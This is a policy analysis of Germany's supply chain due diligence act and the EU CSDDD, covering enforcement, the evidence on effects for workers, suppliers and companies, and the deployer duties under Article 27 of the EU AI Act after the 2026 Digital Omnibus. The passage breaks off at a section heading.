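The Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive (CSDDD) requires member states to impose duties similar to the German ones and to appoint an authority to supervise compliance. The EU adopted it in 2024 and narrowed it in 2026, before any company had to comply. The amendment also dropped a common rule on civil liability, so whether victims can sue will depend on national law. Member states must write the directive into their law by 26 July 2028, and companies must comply from July 2029.

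| Rules | Companies covered | Estimated number in Germany |
|---|---|---|
| German act since 2024 | At least 1,000 employees in Germany | 5,200 |
| EU directive of 2024 | More than 1,000 employees and 450 million euros in turnover | 800 |
| EU directive after the 2026 amendment | More than 5,000 employees and 1.5 billion euros in turnover | 150 |

The two lower figures are estimates by the Federal Statistical Office for companies based in Germany, so they leave out foreign companies with German branches. Even allowing for that, nearly all the companies now under the German act would no longer be covered.

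The directive contains a clause meant to stop member states from using it to lower existing protection, and campaign groups argue that this rules out the coalition's plan. They made the same argument in 2024, when the previous government wanted to reduce the act's coverage to a third. A legal opinion by Anne-Christin Mittwoch, a law professor at Halle, concluded that citing the directive to reduce the number of companies covered would breach EU law (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Geplante Abschwächung des Lieferkettengesetzes wäre rechtswidrig*). Germanwatch and Oxfam commissioned the opinion, and no court has decided the question.

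### The case for the cuts

Companies object to the act's cost, the duplication it causes and its effect on small firms. A company under the act may also owe an EU sustainability report that covers some of the same ground. It must then adapt the systems it set up for the act to meet the directive. Small suppliers are outside the act but still receive questionnaires from their customers, often a different one from each. In a statement recorded by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, small and medium-sized German firms asked the government to align the act with the EU rules of 2024 to create legal certainty and avoid unnecessary burdens.

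The cuts go well beyond merging reports. The objection to duplication is strong where two reports cover the same facts, and an authority could accept one report for both purposes. Little would be lost if it still asked the questions that make German reports comparable.

The changes also do little for small suppliers. These firms never had to report, so ending the reporting duty does not directly help them. Their burden comes from how large buyers carry out risk analysis, which the bill still requires. BAFA's advice against blanket questionnaires addressed the problem more directly, but BAFA has since lost staff and cut back its contact with companies. Limiting the law to 150 companies would remove many of those that send questionnaires, but the ones still covered would be among those with the most suppliers.

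Defenders of the act also question how many companies want the cuts. The development ministry's *Wie wirkt das Lieferkettensorgfaltspflichtengesetz (LkSG)?* (BMZ, 2025) cites a JARO Institute survey in which only 8 percent of companies saw a need to reduce the due diligence duties. Companies that care about the subject are more likely to answer such a survey, so the true share is probably higher. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that business as a whole finds the duties unbearable, and a company can dislike the forms without objecting to the duties.

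Campaigners draw the opposite lesson from the act's problems. *Two years of the German Supply Chain Act* (Brüggemann 2025), a study for a human rights organisation and two church aid agencies, finds some early positive effects along with shortcomings in the law and its implementation, and calls for more effective enforcement. One would expect this recommendation from organisations that support complainants and campaigned for strong laws. They are right, though, that Germany has hardly tried effective enforcement, since BAFA had carried out no on-site inspection and issued one order before the government began to scale back supervision.

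### How supervision fades while the duty remains

The Bundestag has not repealed any of the six duties in the act. In December 2026, going by the statute alone, a company with 2,000 employees in Germany would still have to analyse its risks every year, take preventive measures and file a report. The law firm ADVANT Beiten reminded companies in October 2025 that they remained bound by the act for the time being.

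The chance that a company will be checked has fallen sharply. In 2024 BAFA began enough checks on its own initiative to reach about one in six of the companies covered. In the first five months of 2026 it began 13, all prompted by tips, because the ministry had not finished preparing a plan for that year's routine checks. BAFA also opened 85 checks in response to formal complaints in the first half of 2026. Even if each of these 98 checks concerned a different company, together they would have reached fewer than 2 percent of the companies covered.

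The slowdown is easy to miss in the statistics because BAFA was still completing older cases after new checks had become rare. It completed 386 checks in the first nine months of 2025 and 331 in the following eight, nearly the same monthly rate. Meanwhile, complaints were arriving faster than before, and BAFA finished only three complaint checks in the first half of 2026.

Each step was an administrative decision that a minister or agency could take without parliament, and most can be reversed the same way. The posts are still in the budget, and the economics ministry could approve a plan for routine checks or withdraw its instruction on fines. It will be harder to replace the experienced staff who have left and the missing years of company reports.

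The government had also planned to evaluate by 30 June 2026 whether the act was improving human rights protection in supply chains. In October 2025 it was still discussing how to do this and wanted to coordinate the work with the implementation of the directive and a planned EU evaluation. The coalition has therefore decided to release most companies from the act without an official finding on whether it worked. Meanwhile, companies that take the duties seriously are paying for audits and better purchasing terms, and competitors that ignore them run little risk of a penalty.

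## What the two laws changed for workers, suppliers and companies

There is no official evaluation of the German act, so the evidence on its effects comes from unions and campaign groups that have used it, economists who study imports, and surveys of managers. There is less evidence on the French law outside court cases. The clearest payment to workers from those cases is the 8,000 euros that nine former Yves Rocher employees won in 2026. The quality of the evidence differs between workers, suppliers and companies.

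| Effects on | Main evidence | How strong it is |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | Individual cases, mostly told by those who brought them | Good evidence that the German act has helped some people, but none on how many or on average conditions |
| Suppliers and trade | Import statistics, including one comparison of similar firms | Moderate evidence that some firms left risky countries, little on what happened to the suppliers |
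| Companies | A comparison of French firms' profits, plus interviews and surveys | Moderate evidence that the French law did not hurt profits, weak evidence on internal practice |

### The truck drivers at Gräfenhausen

In the best documented case, about 60 truck drivers, mostly from Uzbekistan and Georgia, stopped at the Gräfenhausen motorway rest area in Hesse in March and April 2023 and demanded about 100,000 euros in wages from the Polish haulier they drove for. The haulier sent men in an armoured vehicle, apparently to seize the trucks, but the police stopped them, and the haulier eventually paid. In August about 150 drivers gathered at the same place because the same company owed them around 500,000 euros, an average of more than 3,000 euros each.

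This time the haulier refused to pay, and it may already have been insolvent. In *Exposing Exploitation*, Diekmann (2026) describes how the drivers' supporters turned to the German act. A foundation linked to the trade unions used the cargo on the trucks to trace the chain of contracts up to large companies in Germany, which had ordered the transport through intermediaries and had no contract with the haulier or the drivers. The act required these companies to deal with a supplier that far down the chain only if they had substantiated knowledge of a violation. They had denied knowing of any in the spring, but they could no longer do so after the first strike.

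Some drivers began a hunger strike in mid-September. The labour minister had just called for a special review of the haulier's customers. BAFA investigated at the rest area and contacted the companies whose goods were on the trucks. The companies then paid the missing wages through the church, and the drivers ended their ten-week strike on 3 October. BAFA issued no orders that year, so its pressure was enough in this case.

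There is a good argument that the act made a difference. The drivers could have sued the haulier, but it was insolvent and a judgment would have brought them little, whereas the act directed attention to companies that could pay. But the circumstances were extraordinary. Drivers went on hunger strike, a minister and the press supported them, and those who had already received their wages stayed until everyone had. Diekmann concludes that the law would have achieved little without this solidarity and the supporters' documentation. The study relies on documents and one interview, with a representative of the foundation that mediated for the drivers, so the companies' reasons for paying can only be inferred.

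Workers also usually can't read their customers' names off the goods. The strike did not end the practice. In 2025 drivers stopped work again. Most were Zimbabweans employed by a Slovak haulier, and a major German corporation was at the top of the chain.

### Two drivers who did not strike

Most drivers with a wage claim pursue it alone. Faire Mobilität, the German trade union federation's advice network for workers from central and eastern Europe, describes two of them in *Das Lieferkettensorgfaltspflichtengesetz (LkSG) wirkt* (2025).

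One was a Georgian who had slept in his truck every night for at least four months. He worked only in Germany, which entitled him to the German minimum wage. But his contract was with a Polish company set up by the owner of a German haulier, and it promised him only the Polish median wage for truck drivers. The German haulier told him to take his complaint to the Polish company. His adviser then used the freight papers to identify the largest customer, a chain of home improvement stores. The chain was not liable for his wages, but its human rights officer offered to help and acted as a go-between. The driver received the cost of a hotel and 2,000 euros, part of what he had claimed.

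The other driver came from Central Asia and was missing four months' pay in 2024. Two freight forwarders were legally liable for his wages on the trips he had made for them. One paid and the other refused. He then complained to the customers named in his papers, among them retail chains and food manufacturers that the act covered, and the forwarder that had refused soon compensated him. He already had a right to this money under minimum wage law. Because the forwarder cared more about its customers than about him, the act gave him a way to enforce that right without going to court.

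His adviser, Anna Weirich, was less impressed by the customers. Several promised to stand up for workers' rights, but also pointed out that the forwarders already had procedures for detecting abuses, which had turned up nothing unusual. Weirich concluded that compliance can mean producing documents for a company to refer to later. The network believed that working conditions in the sector had hardly changed since Gräfenhausen.

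### Unions in Turkey, Latin America and Pakistan

*The Impact of Due Diligence Legislation* (Schufft 2026) is the largest collection of cases. It draws on 21 interviews from the second half of 2025 with unions, campaign groups, associations and companies. Its publishers, Germanwatch and Misereor, campaign for a strong act, and Misereor has filed complaints under it. They chose the examples to illustrate how the act works and do not present them as a full assessment. The collection can therefore show that the act sometimes helps, but not how often.

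Schufft tends to give the most favorable version of each case. For example, Schufft writes that the Georgian driver "was finally paid his wage" but does not mention that he received only part of his claim.

One of the strongest cases is from Turkey, where a German retailer tried to keep its employees out of a union, Tez Koop-Is. The union still signed up enough of the workforce to qualify for recognition under Turkish law. The company sued to overturn the recognition, a common tactic in Turkey that can delay bargaining. Tez Koop-Is sought help from the German union ver.di and the international federation UNI Global Union, and together they threatened legal action under the German act. The company agreed to negotiate, and the resulting collective agreement gives nearly 1,000 current employees and all future hires significantly better pay.

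This is a large and lasting gain, but the account comes from UNI Global Union, which took part in the campaign. The unions increased international pressure while threatening to use the act, so the threat may not have been decisive. It probably had some effect, because a company's clearest duties under the act are to its own staff.

Workers on banana plantations in Ecuador and Costa Rica had more mixed results. Their unions complained to four German supermarket chains about pay below the minimum wage and planes that sprayed pesticides over people in the fields. One supplier paid wages it had withheld, another stopped using employment agencies, and suppliers of a third chain now pay the minimum wage. But Schufft reports that two of the four chains still refuse to develop effective measures with the people affected, and the complaint against them has gone to BAFA. Some of the evidence for the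 gains comes from Oxfam, which helped bring the complaints, and from Brüggemann, whose study was published by one of the organisations that supported them.

Schufft reports no gains for the workers in a case from Pakistan. The union NTUF complained to a German textile discounter about a supplier that had dismissed many union members. The discounter at first agreed to talks, then refused to take responsibility for the supplier's actions. BAFA decided that the discounter had not breached the act. According to Schufft, it did not hear the parties before deciding. The union and its supporters have challenged the decision.

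BAFA may have been right on the law, since a supplier's misconduct does not by itself put the German buyer in breach. But the dismissed workers still had no remedy, even though the union had documented a complaint, found two European organisations to support it and taken it to the agency. Nasir Mansoor of the NTUF still called the act "an oxygen tent" for Pakistani unions, because German companies and local suppliers had begun to talk to them.

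### What became of 17 complaints in Mexico

Published success stories leave out the people who complained and got nowhere. A pilot project in Mexico gives a fuller picture because it counted every complaint. The carmakers BMW and Mercedes-Benz and the parts maker ZF set up a joint complaints channel with unions, campaign groups and the German government, open to anyone harmed along their Mexican supply chains, including at mines. The project came out of a government dialogue with the car industry that began in 2020, before the act existed, and joining was voluntary. It shows what a complaints channel can achieve with public money and willing companies, which is more than most companies under the act provide.

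| Stage of the pilot | Number |
|---|---|
| People the campaign informed | Over 100,000 |
| Submissions to the online portal | More than 120 |
| Complaints the pilot admitted | 17 |
| Cases after grouping similar complaints | 10 |
| Cases concluded | 7 |

The first figure is less impressive than it looks. By June 2025 CEREAL, the Mexican labour rights organisation that ran the campaign, had distributed 56,674 printed items and counted about as many indirect contacts, but it had reached at least 905 people through conversations, meetings and presentations. A worker who takes a leaflet on a bus knows the channel exists but may not trust it.

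The German authorities commissioned an evaluation from two researchers at the European University Viadrina. Gläßer and Standow (2025), in *Cross-Company Grievance Mechanisms in Practice*, counted 49 complaints by August 2025. The pilot had rejected 33 as incomplete or outside its rules and admitted 16. Of those, CEREAL had settled six directly. The other ten, grouped into three cases, were still in progress, and none had reached the stage where a supplier must carry out an agreed solution.

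Those three cases probably never finished. *Cross-company grievance mechanism in practice*, on the labour ministry's CSR in Deutschland website, gives a final count of seven of the 17 complaints resolved, while the foreword to the evaluation refers to seven of ten cases. Both figures can be right only if each concluded case contained a single complaint. That would leave ten complaints in three cases, the same backlog as in August. The pilot grouped complaints when several people reported the same problem, such as a polluted river, so it seems to have settled the simpler individual disputes and left the shared problems open.

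The totals also do not show what the seven successful complainants received. A case would count as concluded whether it ended with back pay, an apology or a referral to another office. The two complainants the evaluators interviewed were generally satisfied with how CEREAL had handled their cases up to then. Other workers feared reprisals for talking to researchers and did not want to be interviewed.

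Many of the problems arose at suppliers, where most of the harm occurred. The three companies had told their suppliers about the channel only in a digital letter, and some suppliers had never heard of it when CEREAL or an investigator approached them. The companies had not written a duty to cooperate into supply contracts either, and investigators did not know whether they could enter a site or whether anyone would act on their findings. Company representatives told Gläßer and Standow that they had kept their distance to protect the channel's independence. That is a reason to stay out of individual cases, but it does not explain why the companies did not require suppliers to cooperate.

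The campaign groups in the project are more critical. Writing on their behalf in *Beyond the Pilot*, Pieper (2026) says that the companies' commitment declined once the channel was running, and that they resisted the publication of research that revealed systemic risks. Pieper also blames the project's design. A committee of all the participants had to agree on everyday decisions, so a disagreement could hold up a case. Pieper adds that the working phase was too short after years of planning. The portal opened in autumn 2024 and closed in November 2025.

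Two of the original five companies left before the pilot started, and the pilot ended on 31 December 2025 because the partners could not agree on how to continue. Pieper and the ministry official who wrote the evaluation's foreword both link this to the political retreat in Berlin and Brussels. As the due diligence laws came under attack, no other company wanted to join, and the existing members questioned the value of doing more than the law required.

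### Whether buyers improve conditions or leave

A company that discovers danger at a supplier can press for improvements or buy elsewhere. Leaving is often cheaper and immediately removes the danger from the company's risk analysis, but it may not help the supplier's workers. The German act therefore treats leaving as a last resort. Opponents of due diligence laws argue that companies leave anyway, and that this hurts poor countries.

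Kolev-Schaefer and Neligan (2024) make this case in *Due diligence*, written for the German Economic Institute (IW), which business associations fund. They found that German clothing imports from countries such as Bangladesh and Pakistan, where labour standards are poorly enforced, had fallen by more than 20 percent since the act took effect. Of the companies they surveyed, more than one in eight said they were increasingly buying or producing in countries with high standards. The share was 22 percent among companies that the act affected directly or through their customers.

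The import figure is a weak basis for blaming the act. It covers one sector and compares only two consecutive years, and shops that order too much one year will order less the next. Kolev-Schaefer and Neligan do not think that falling German demand explains the drop. But before attributing it to the act, one would want to know whether imports from Bangladesh also fell in neighbouring countries without such a law, or among German importers too small for the act to cover. The survey is better evidence that some companies are moving, although companies choose suppliers for several reasons, and a manager who dislikes the act has some motive to blame it.

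*The Limits of Local Laws in Global Supply Chains* (Koetter, Ludolph and colleagues, 2025), by economists at the Halle Institute for Economic Research (IWH), uses a stronger design. In June 2020 a newspaper reported, based on a leaked government paper, that the planned act would cover companies with at least 500 employees. The study compares 330 firms with 500 to 600 employees, which now had reason to expect the new duties, with 299 firms with 400 to 499 employees, which did not. The two groups are otherwise similar, and the pandemic should have disrupted both in much the same way.

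Customs records show what each firm bought and from which country. The researchers classified a purchase as high-risk if its country and sector scored at least 50 out of 100 on a commercial index of environmental, social and governance risks. Their model, in simplified form, is:

imports = exp(β × Treated × After × HighRisk + other terms)

Treated is 1 for the larger firms, After is 1 for the second half of 2020, and HighRisk is 1 for high-risk purchases, and each is 0 otherwise. Their product is 1 only when all three apply, so β captures how the larger firms' high-risk imports changed after the leak compared with everything else. The other terms account for differences between firms and for events that affect everyone who imports a given product from a given country, such as a lockdown that closes factories there.

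High-risk imports fell by about 21 percent in the stricter version of the model (β = −0.236, and exp(−0.236) ≈ 0.79) and by about 12 percent in a less strict version. Koetter and colleagues report a fall of up to 23 percent, which is close to the figure obtained by reading the stricter version's coefficient directly as a percentage. Most of the change came from firms that stopped buying a product from a risky country altogether. The chance that a firm imported such a product fell by more than three percentage points, while the value of the purchases that continued did not change significantly.

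The average firm's total high-risk imports fell too little to distinguish from chance. The fall was clearer, at roughly 17 to 19 percent, among firms audited by one of the four largest accounting groups, though this result is only marginally significant. Koetter and colleagues suggest that these auditors' expertise helped their clients react quickly.

This is the best evidence that due diligence duties can make firms leave, but it does not directly measure the act's effects. The government later raised the threshold to 1,000 employees, so firms of this size were responding to a duty that never applied to them. The study covers only the first six months after the leak. The customs data also identify countries rather than suppliers, so the researchers use the products that firms stopped importing to infer that they cut ties.

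Larger companies may behave differently. Firms with fewer than 1,000 employees import high-risk goods worth about 375,000 euros a year on average, compared with 22 million euros for larger firms. A small buyer is unlikely to persuade a factory to rebuild its fire exits, so its realistic choice is to stop buying there. A larger buyer has more influence over its suppliers and more to lose by replacing them.

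Koetter and colleagues cite other research in which suppliers' workers did benefit. One study found that wages at Costa Rican suppliers rose when their multinational customers adopted responsible sourcing standards. Another found that a Californian law reduced human rights abuses among suppliers, although it only requires companies to disclose what due diligence they do. This finding counts against sceptics' expectation that a disclosure duty will produce little more than documents.

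Leaving a supplier is sometimes the right decision. Smallholders in Honduras, where many people have been killed in a long conflict over land with palm oil companies, complained to German buyers about one supplier. Schufft reports that a chemical company and two food manufacturers, among others, stopped buying from it, as the smallholders had asked. This would look the same in trade statistics as a retailer dropping a Bangladeshi factory to avoid paperwork, so someone has to ask the people affected to tell the two apart.

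### Profits in France

According to the University of Zurich's *Economic Success and Ethical Supply Chains Not Mutually Exclusive*, Bernhard Reinsberg of the University of Glasgow and Christoph Steinert of the University of Zurich found no sign that the French vigilance law had reduced companies' profits or revenue. Business associations also argue that due diligence damages companies, and the study tested this with data on more than 11,000 French firms. It compared companies just above the thresholds of 5,000 and 10,000 employees with companies just below them over time. Companies had some higher costs before the law took effect, as they prepared for it. The law did not discourage them from joining voluntary schemes such as the UN Global Compact.

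Comparing firms on either side of a threshold is a sound method, and the French law has been in force long enough to show lasting effects. But campaigners estimate that the law covers only about 300 companies, so the result depends on far fewer firms than the total of 11,000. With so few firms, the comparison could miss a small loss, but it would be less likely to miss one large enough to threaten French business.

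The finding on profits has little bearing on whether the law protects anyone. Companies might have kept their profits because treating people better is affordable, or because they wrote a plan and went on buying as before, and Reinsberg and Steinert's comparison cannot separate the two explanations. If covered companies had started paying suppliers much more, their accounts might show some trace of it, so the absence of any cost is not entirely good news. Reviews of French plans found few changes to prices or deadlines, which makes the second explanation more likely for many companies.

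### What changed inside German companies

The most detailed account of an internal change comes from an unnamed German car parts supplier in Schufft's report. Its risk analysis under the act found that a group of temporary workers from Nepal, supplied by an outside agency, had been paying recruitment fees out of their wages for costs such as their flights. Such fees can leave migrants in debt before they start work. The company asked the workers what they had paid and reimbursed them. It negotiated a new contract with the agency, which banned these fees, and helped the agency improve its checks. It interviewed the next group of workers before their flight and again after they arrived. An independent third party then reviewed whether the measures had worked.

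The company consulted the people affected, changed a decision and checked the result, which is close to the process set out in the UN Guiding Principles. An employee thought that without the act the company would probably not have noticed the problem so quickly, a modest and believable claim. But the company is anonymous, so outsiders cannot confirm the story, and the workers were on its own premises, where problems are easiest to find and fix.

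Schufft's other interviews suggest that the act gave human rights staff more standing. Many companies created the post of human rights officer, who reports to the board, and sustainability departments gained some of the power they had lacked to enforce their decisions. An expert from a business network said the act had led companies to visit production sites, where they discovered that suppliers' questionnaire answers often had little to do with reality. Madeleine Koalick of the consultancy Sustainable Links said BAFA's checks had created a new kind of pressure inside companies, which helped staff push through ambitious measures.

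The same report also gives less encouraging figures from Systain, a consultancy that reviewed companies' reports under the act. By mid-2024 at least a quarter of the companies had taken no preventive measures. Almost half had identified no risks in their own operations or at direct suppliers, which is hard to believe of large international companies. A third relied mainly on software for their risk analysis. An adviser at the German government's helpdesk on business and human rights told Schufft that box-ticking and passing responsibility on to suppliers were still very common. These findings are consistent with those of UN Global Compact Network Germany, whose 254 companies all had a complaints procedure but could seldom show that it worked.

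Managers sound more positive. *LKSG and CSDDD in a reality check* (2025), from the JARO Institut for sustainability and digitalisation, surveys 1,350 business decision-makers. More than half of large companies were investing in human rights and environmental protection, and half of German companies thought the act gave them an advantage over competitors elsewhere in the EU. The institute concludes that the act works, but the answers can't support that conclusion, because a company may have made the same investments before 2023 and managers tend to describe their own spending favourably.

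The survey also found that planned changes to the EU directive had made half of the companies uncertain. Schufft's interviewees reported that, before any law changed, the political debate had slowed implementation and companies had cut jobs and halted measures in their supply chains. Together with the Halle study, in which firms reacted to a leak, this suggests that companies respond to the enforcement they expect as much as to the text of the law. The halted measures are also some evidence that the act had changed what companies did.

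### Why nobody has measured the harm

A 2025 research review by the German Institute for Human Rights, the country's national human rights body, found few scientific studies of how due diligence rules affect the people they are meant to protect. Schufft, who reports the finding, suggests that this is because change takes time, especially at the far end of a supply chain, and because the law is meant to prevent harm, so its successes are harms that did not happen.

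The second explanation holds for rare disasters, because nobody can show that a particular factory would have collapsed without the act. It is much weaker for common harms such as unpaid overtime, crushed fingers or wages below the legal minimum, which happen often enough to be counted before and after a law.

The practical obstacles are harder to overcome. A researcher must know which factories supply the companies under the law, but companies do not have to publish their suppliers' names, and German customs data do not include those names. The number of complaints is a poor substitute for direct measurement, because it can rise when a factory becomes more dangerous or when workers begin to trust the hotline. Audits that the buyer pays for are also weak evidence, because both the buyer and the supplier benefit from a good result.

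A credible study would need data on wages, hours and injuries, collected from the suppliers' workers by someone independent of the buyers, starting before the duty applies. It would also need a comparison group, such as factories whose German customers fall just below the size threshold. This comparison would be imperfect because one factory may sell to both kinds of customer, and large companies pass their requirements on to smaller ones. If the law improves conditions in the comparison factories too, the study will underestimate its effect.

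The researchers would also have to follow workers at factories that lose customers. Suppose a retailer buys from ten factories, two of which force their staff to work overtime. If the retailer drops those two, the share of its suppliers with forced overtime falls from 20 percent to zero, although nobody works fewer hours. In a study of only current suppliers, this would look like a complete success.

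The planned cut to the German act's coverage could make such a study possible. The act now covers about 2,900 German companies according to Schufft, or about 5,200 according to BAFA. If only about 150 remain covered, thousands will lose their duties at the same time, and researchers could compare workers at those companies' suppliers with workers at the suppliers of companies still covered. Researchers would have to start measuring before the change, and they would have no new company reports to draw on.

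## What Article 27 of the AI Act requires of deployers

In the summer of 2026, while Germany was planning to cut back its supply chain act, the EU finished amending the AI Act. The amendments kept the fundamental rights impact assessment but postponed it by sixteen months and made it easier for deployers to complete using documents they already have.

The Digital Omnibus on AI amended Article 27. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), it appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and took effect three days later. RGPD's *Fundamental rights impact assessment for high-risk AI systems* reproduces the amended article, which has only five paragraphs.

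### Who must assess, and who need not

Whether an organisation has to carry out the assessment depends on the system and on who uses it. The system has to fall under Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, which covers areas such as biometrics, education, employment, essential services, policing, migration and the courts. Article 27 excludes critical infrastructure, such as water and electricity supply, although it is on the list. It also excludes systems that are high-risk because they form part of a regulated product, such as a medical device.

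Public bodies and private organisations that provide public services must assess every other system on the list. The Act's preamble gives education, health care, social services, housing and the administration of justice as examples of such services. Other deployers must assess only systems used to judge a person's creditworthiness, or to assess risk or set prices in life and health insurance.

| Organisation and use | Must it assess? |
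|---|---|
| A city uses AI to help decide housing benefit claims | Yes |
| A public university uses AI to rank job applicants | Yes |
| A retailer uses the same software to rank job applicants | No |
| A bank uses AI to score people who apply for loans | Yes |
| The same bank uses AI to rank job applicants | No |
| An insurer uses AI to price health insurance | Yes |
| The same insurer uses AI to price car insurance | No |

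Most private employers have no duty under Article 27. A university with the duty and a retailer without it could reject the same applicant for the same bad reason, so the duty does not match the size of the risk. The Spanish consumer federation CECU criticises this limited scope in *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (2025). Private employers still have to tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work, and will usually need a data protection impact assessment (DPIA), which EU data protection law requires before risky processing of personal data.

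The hardest deployers to classify will be private organisations that do public work, such as a company that manages social housing for a city. The Commission has drafted an explanatory notice on which deployers must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment.

A provider can also exempt its customers from Article 27 by deciding that a system on the list is not high-risk because it poses no significant risk. It cannot do this if the system profiles people. The Omnibus still requires the provider to register such a system in an EU database. But the provider no longer has to publish its reasons or the countries where it sells the system, according to EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by nine campaign groups including Amnesty International. A group that suspects a city of using an unassessed high-risk tool will therefore have less public information to check.

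### First use, and systems already on sale

A deployer must finish the assessment before it first uses the system. In similar cases, a term Article 27 does not define, it may rely on an earlier assessment or on one that the provider carried out. A town that buys the same benefits software as forty other towns could adopt the vendor's assessment, even though the vendor has a financial interest in the sale and has had no contact with the town's claimants.

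After the initial assessment, the deployer must update the information if it considers that something has changed or is out of date, but Article 27 does not require a yearly review. If a bank's scoring model begins to refuse more young applicants because rents have risen, Article 27 does not require the bank to check for such changes, and the bank has to update its assessment only if it notices them.

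The duty starts on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. The preamble to the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) explains that technical standards and national authorities were not ready, and that keeping the old date could have raised costs significantly. These reasons are only partly convincing for Article 27. A deployer does need the provider's information about a system's known risks, which providers must now supply from the same day. But a city doesn't need a technical standard to describe how its officials handle claims.

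Some systems may be exempt for much longer, because the Act exempts systems that were on the market before the start date unless their design changes significantly afterwards. The Omnibus preamble adds that if one unit was sold before that date, other units of the same type and model can go into service later without additional obligations. The exemption covers "operators", which include deployers according to the definitions in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

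On a natural reading, a bank that buys a scoring system in 2029 would not have to do an assessment if the vendor had sold the unchanged model to someone else in 2027. The preamble mostly discusses the exemption as it applies to providers, so an authority might read it more narrowly. Banks retrain scoring models on new data, so whether the exemption applies may depend heavily on whether retraining counts as a significant change of design. EDRi objects that the rule encourages providers to sell early.

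The deadline for older systems that public authorities use is 2 August 2030. Article 27 applies to first use, so it is unclear what an authority that has used a system since 2024 would have to do by then.

### The six items and the draft questionnaire

Article 27 requires a deployer to submit its assessment on a template from the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees the Act. The Commission published a draft on 16 November 2026. According to the Commission's notice, *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, the AI Office wrote the draft with input from the EU's fundamental rights agency. Deployers will have to use the final version, which the Commission also plans to offer as an online tool. Anyone can comment on the draft until 15 January 2027. Deployers had until 4 December 2026 to volunteer to test it on one of their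 systems.

The draft follows the structure of Article 27(1), which lists six items. The table goes through them in order for a city that uses AI to help decide housing benefit claims. The second column gives an answer nearly any city could paste in, and the third gives one the city could write only after investigating.

| Required item | Standard text | An answer that needs a finding |
|---|---|---|
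| The processes in which the deployer will use the system | "The system supports staff in handling claims" | The step at which officials see the score, and what happens to a claim with a bad one |
| The period and frequency of use | "Daily, for the length of the contract" | None, because this is a plain fact |
| The categories of people likely to be affected | "Benefit claimants" | The claimants whom the system may treat differently, such as people with irregular wages |
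| The specific risks of harm to those people | "Errors and bias are possible" | How often the system wrongly rejects each group, and what a rejected family loses |
| Human oversight, according to the provider's instructions | A paragraph from the provider's manual | How many claims an official reviews in an hour, and how often officials overrule the system |
| Measures if the risks materialise, including governance and complaints | "Claimants may appeal in the usual way" | Who can switch the system off, and how a claimant learns that AI was involved |

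Most items on the list require description. A deployer can answer those on processes, timing and oversight truthfully and completely without learning anything about its effect on people. The item on affected groups requires some thought, but a deployer can name the groups without speaking to them.

Only the fourth item, on risks, requires the deployer to reach a conclusion about harm, and how much it demands depends mostly on the word "specific". The Act defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. A deployer that lists "discrimination" without estimating either has arguably not described a risk. The French courts rejected La Poste's risk map for similar vagueness, though under a different law.

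The deployer must also take the provider's information into account. Providers have to disclose known circumstances in which a system may endanger fundamental rights and, where appropriate, how well it performs for particular groups. If the provider discloses in the manual that the benefits software is less accurate for people with several employers, the city can hardly write that no group faces a particular risk. But if the manual is vague, the city can repeat its wording and truthfully claim to have taken it into account.

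The sixth item covers what the deployer will do after a risk materialises. A DPIA must also set out measures to address risks in advance and assess whether the processing is necessary and proportionate. Article 27 requires neither. A city could comply by recording that its system will probably reject many eligible families, describing a good appeals procedure and then using the system.

Article 27 doesn't require deployers to state whether they considered doing without AI, whether the assessment changed their plan, or how they will measure harm once the system is running. Other parts of the Act fill some of these gaps by requiring deployers to monitor how a high-risk system operates and to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. But these duties apply regardless of what deployers wrote in the assessment.

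The AI Office could still improve on the article's list through the wording of the final questions. Deployers asked about "human oversight" may copy a paragraph from the manual, but they would have to give numbers if asked how many officials will check how many cases. The AI Office has some freedom to word questions this way because deployers must complete the form. It has less freedom to add subjects, since its task under Article 27 is to help deployers comply "in a simplified manner".

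### What the Omnibus changed in Article 27

The Omnibus rewrote paragraphs 4 and 5, which deal with the DPIA and the template. It did not change paragraphs 1 to 3, so the same organisations must cover the same six items and notify the same authority as under the 2024 text.

Paragraph 4 applies when a DPIA already meets some of the obligations in Article 27. Under the original wording, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, the fundamental rights impact assessment "shall complement" the DPIA. Under the new wording, the deployer may cross-reference or copy the relevant sections of the DPIA. Paragraph 5 already required the AI Office to develop a template questionnaire, and now also requires the template to allow such cross-references and copying where relevant.

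The legal change is smaller than it has been made out to be. "Complement" in the old text could mean a full second assessment or only the parts that the DPIA lacked. Under the new text, the deployer must still do a separate assessment covering all six items, and may borrow from the DPIA only where it already meets the obligation. For the item on risks, a deployer can't lawfully rely on a DPIA that deals only with data breaches.

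EDRi and its co-signatories accept that cross-references can be reasonable where the DPIA actually covers the point. They expect some deployers to claim that their DPIA covers everything and assess nothing further. In their experience, most organisations concentrate on data security in their DPIAs, although a good DPIA should consider all fundamental rights. Some harms also have little to do with personal data. For example, a city can automate benefits decisions unfairly even if it stores every file securely and lawfully.

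Alessandro Mantelero, the legal scholar who traced the origins of Article 27, reached a similar view of DPIAs in advice he wrote for the Commission's research department. *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026) quotes his finding that attention to rights other than data protection is "limited" in practice. He also argued that data protection categories obscure reasoning about other rights. For example, an assessor who starts from a DPIA form asks whether the city has a legal basis for using a claimant's wage records, but may never ask whether the claimant can still pay the rent.

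DPD en xarxa's *DPIA-FRIA Model Template*, a 64-page combined form from a Catalan network of data protection officers, shows how this could happen. It begins with a description of the project "in relation to data processing" and then covers legal bases, consent, storage and the rights to see and correct one's data. This is useful, and a deployer is more likely to finish one form than two. But the person filling it in will have spent many pages thinking about data before reaching other rights.

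Borrowing from a DPIA could improve the new assessment in one respect. The Catalan form has a heading for the opinion of data subjects, because EU data protection law requires organisations to seek their views, or those of their representatives, where appropriate. Article 27 has no such requirement, so a city that copies a careful DPIA would include some consultation that it might otherwise omit.

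### Rating each right separately

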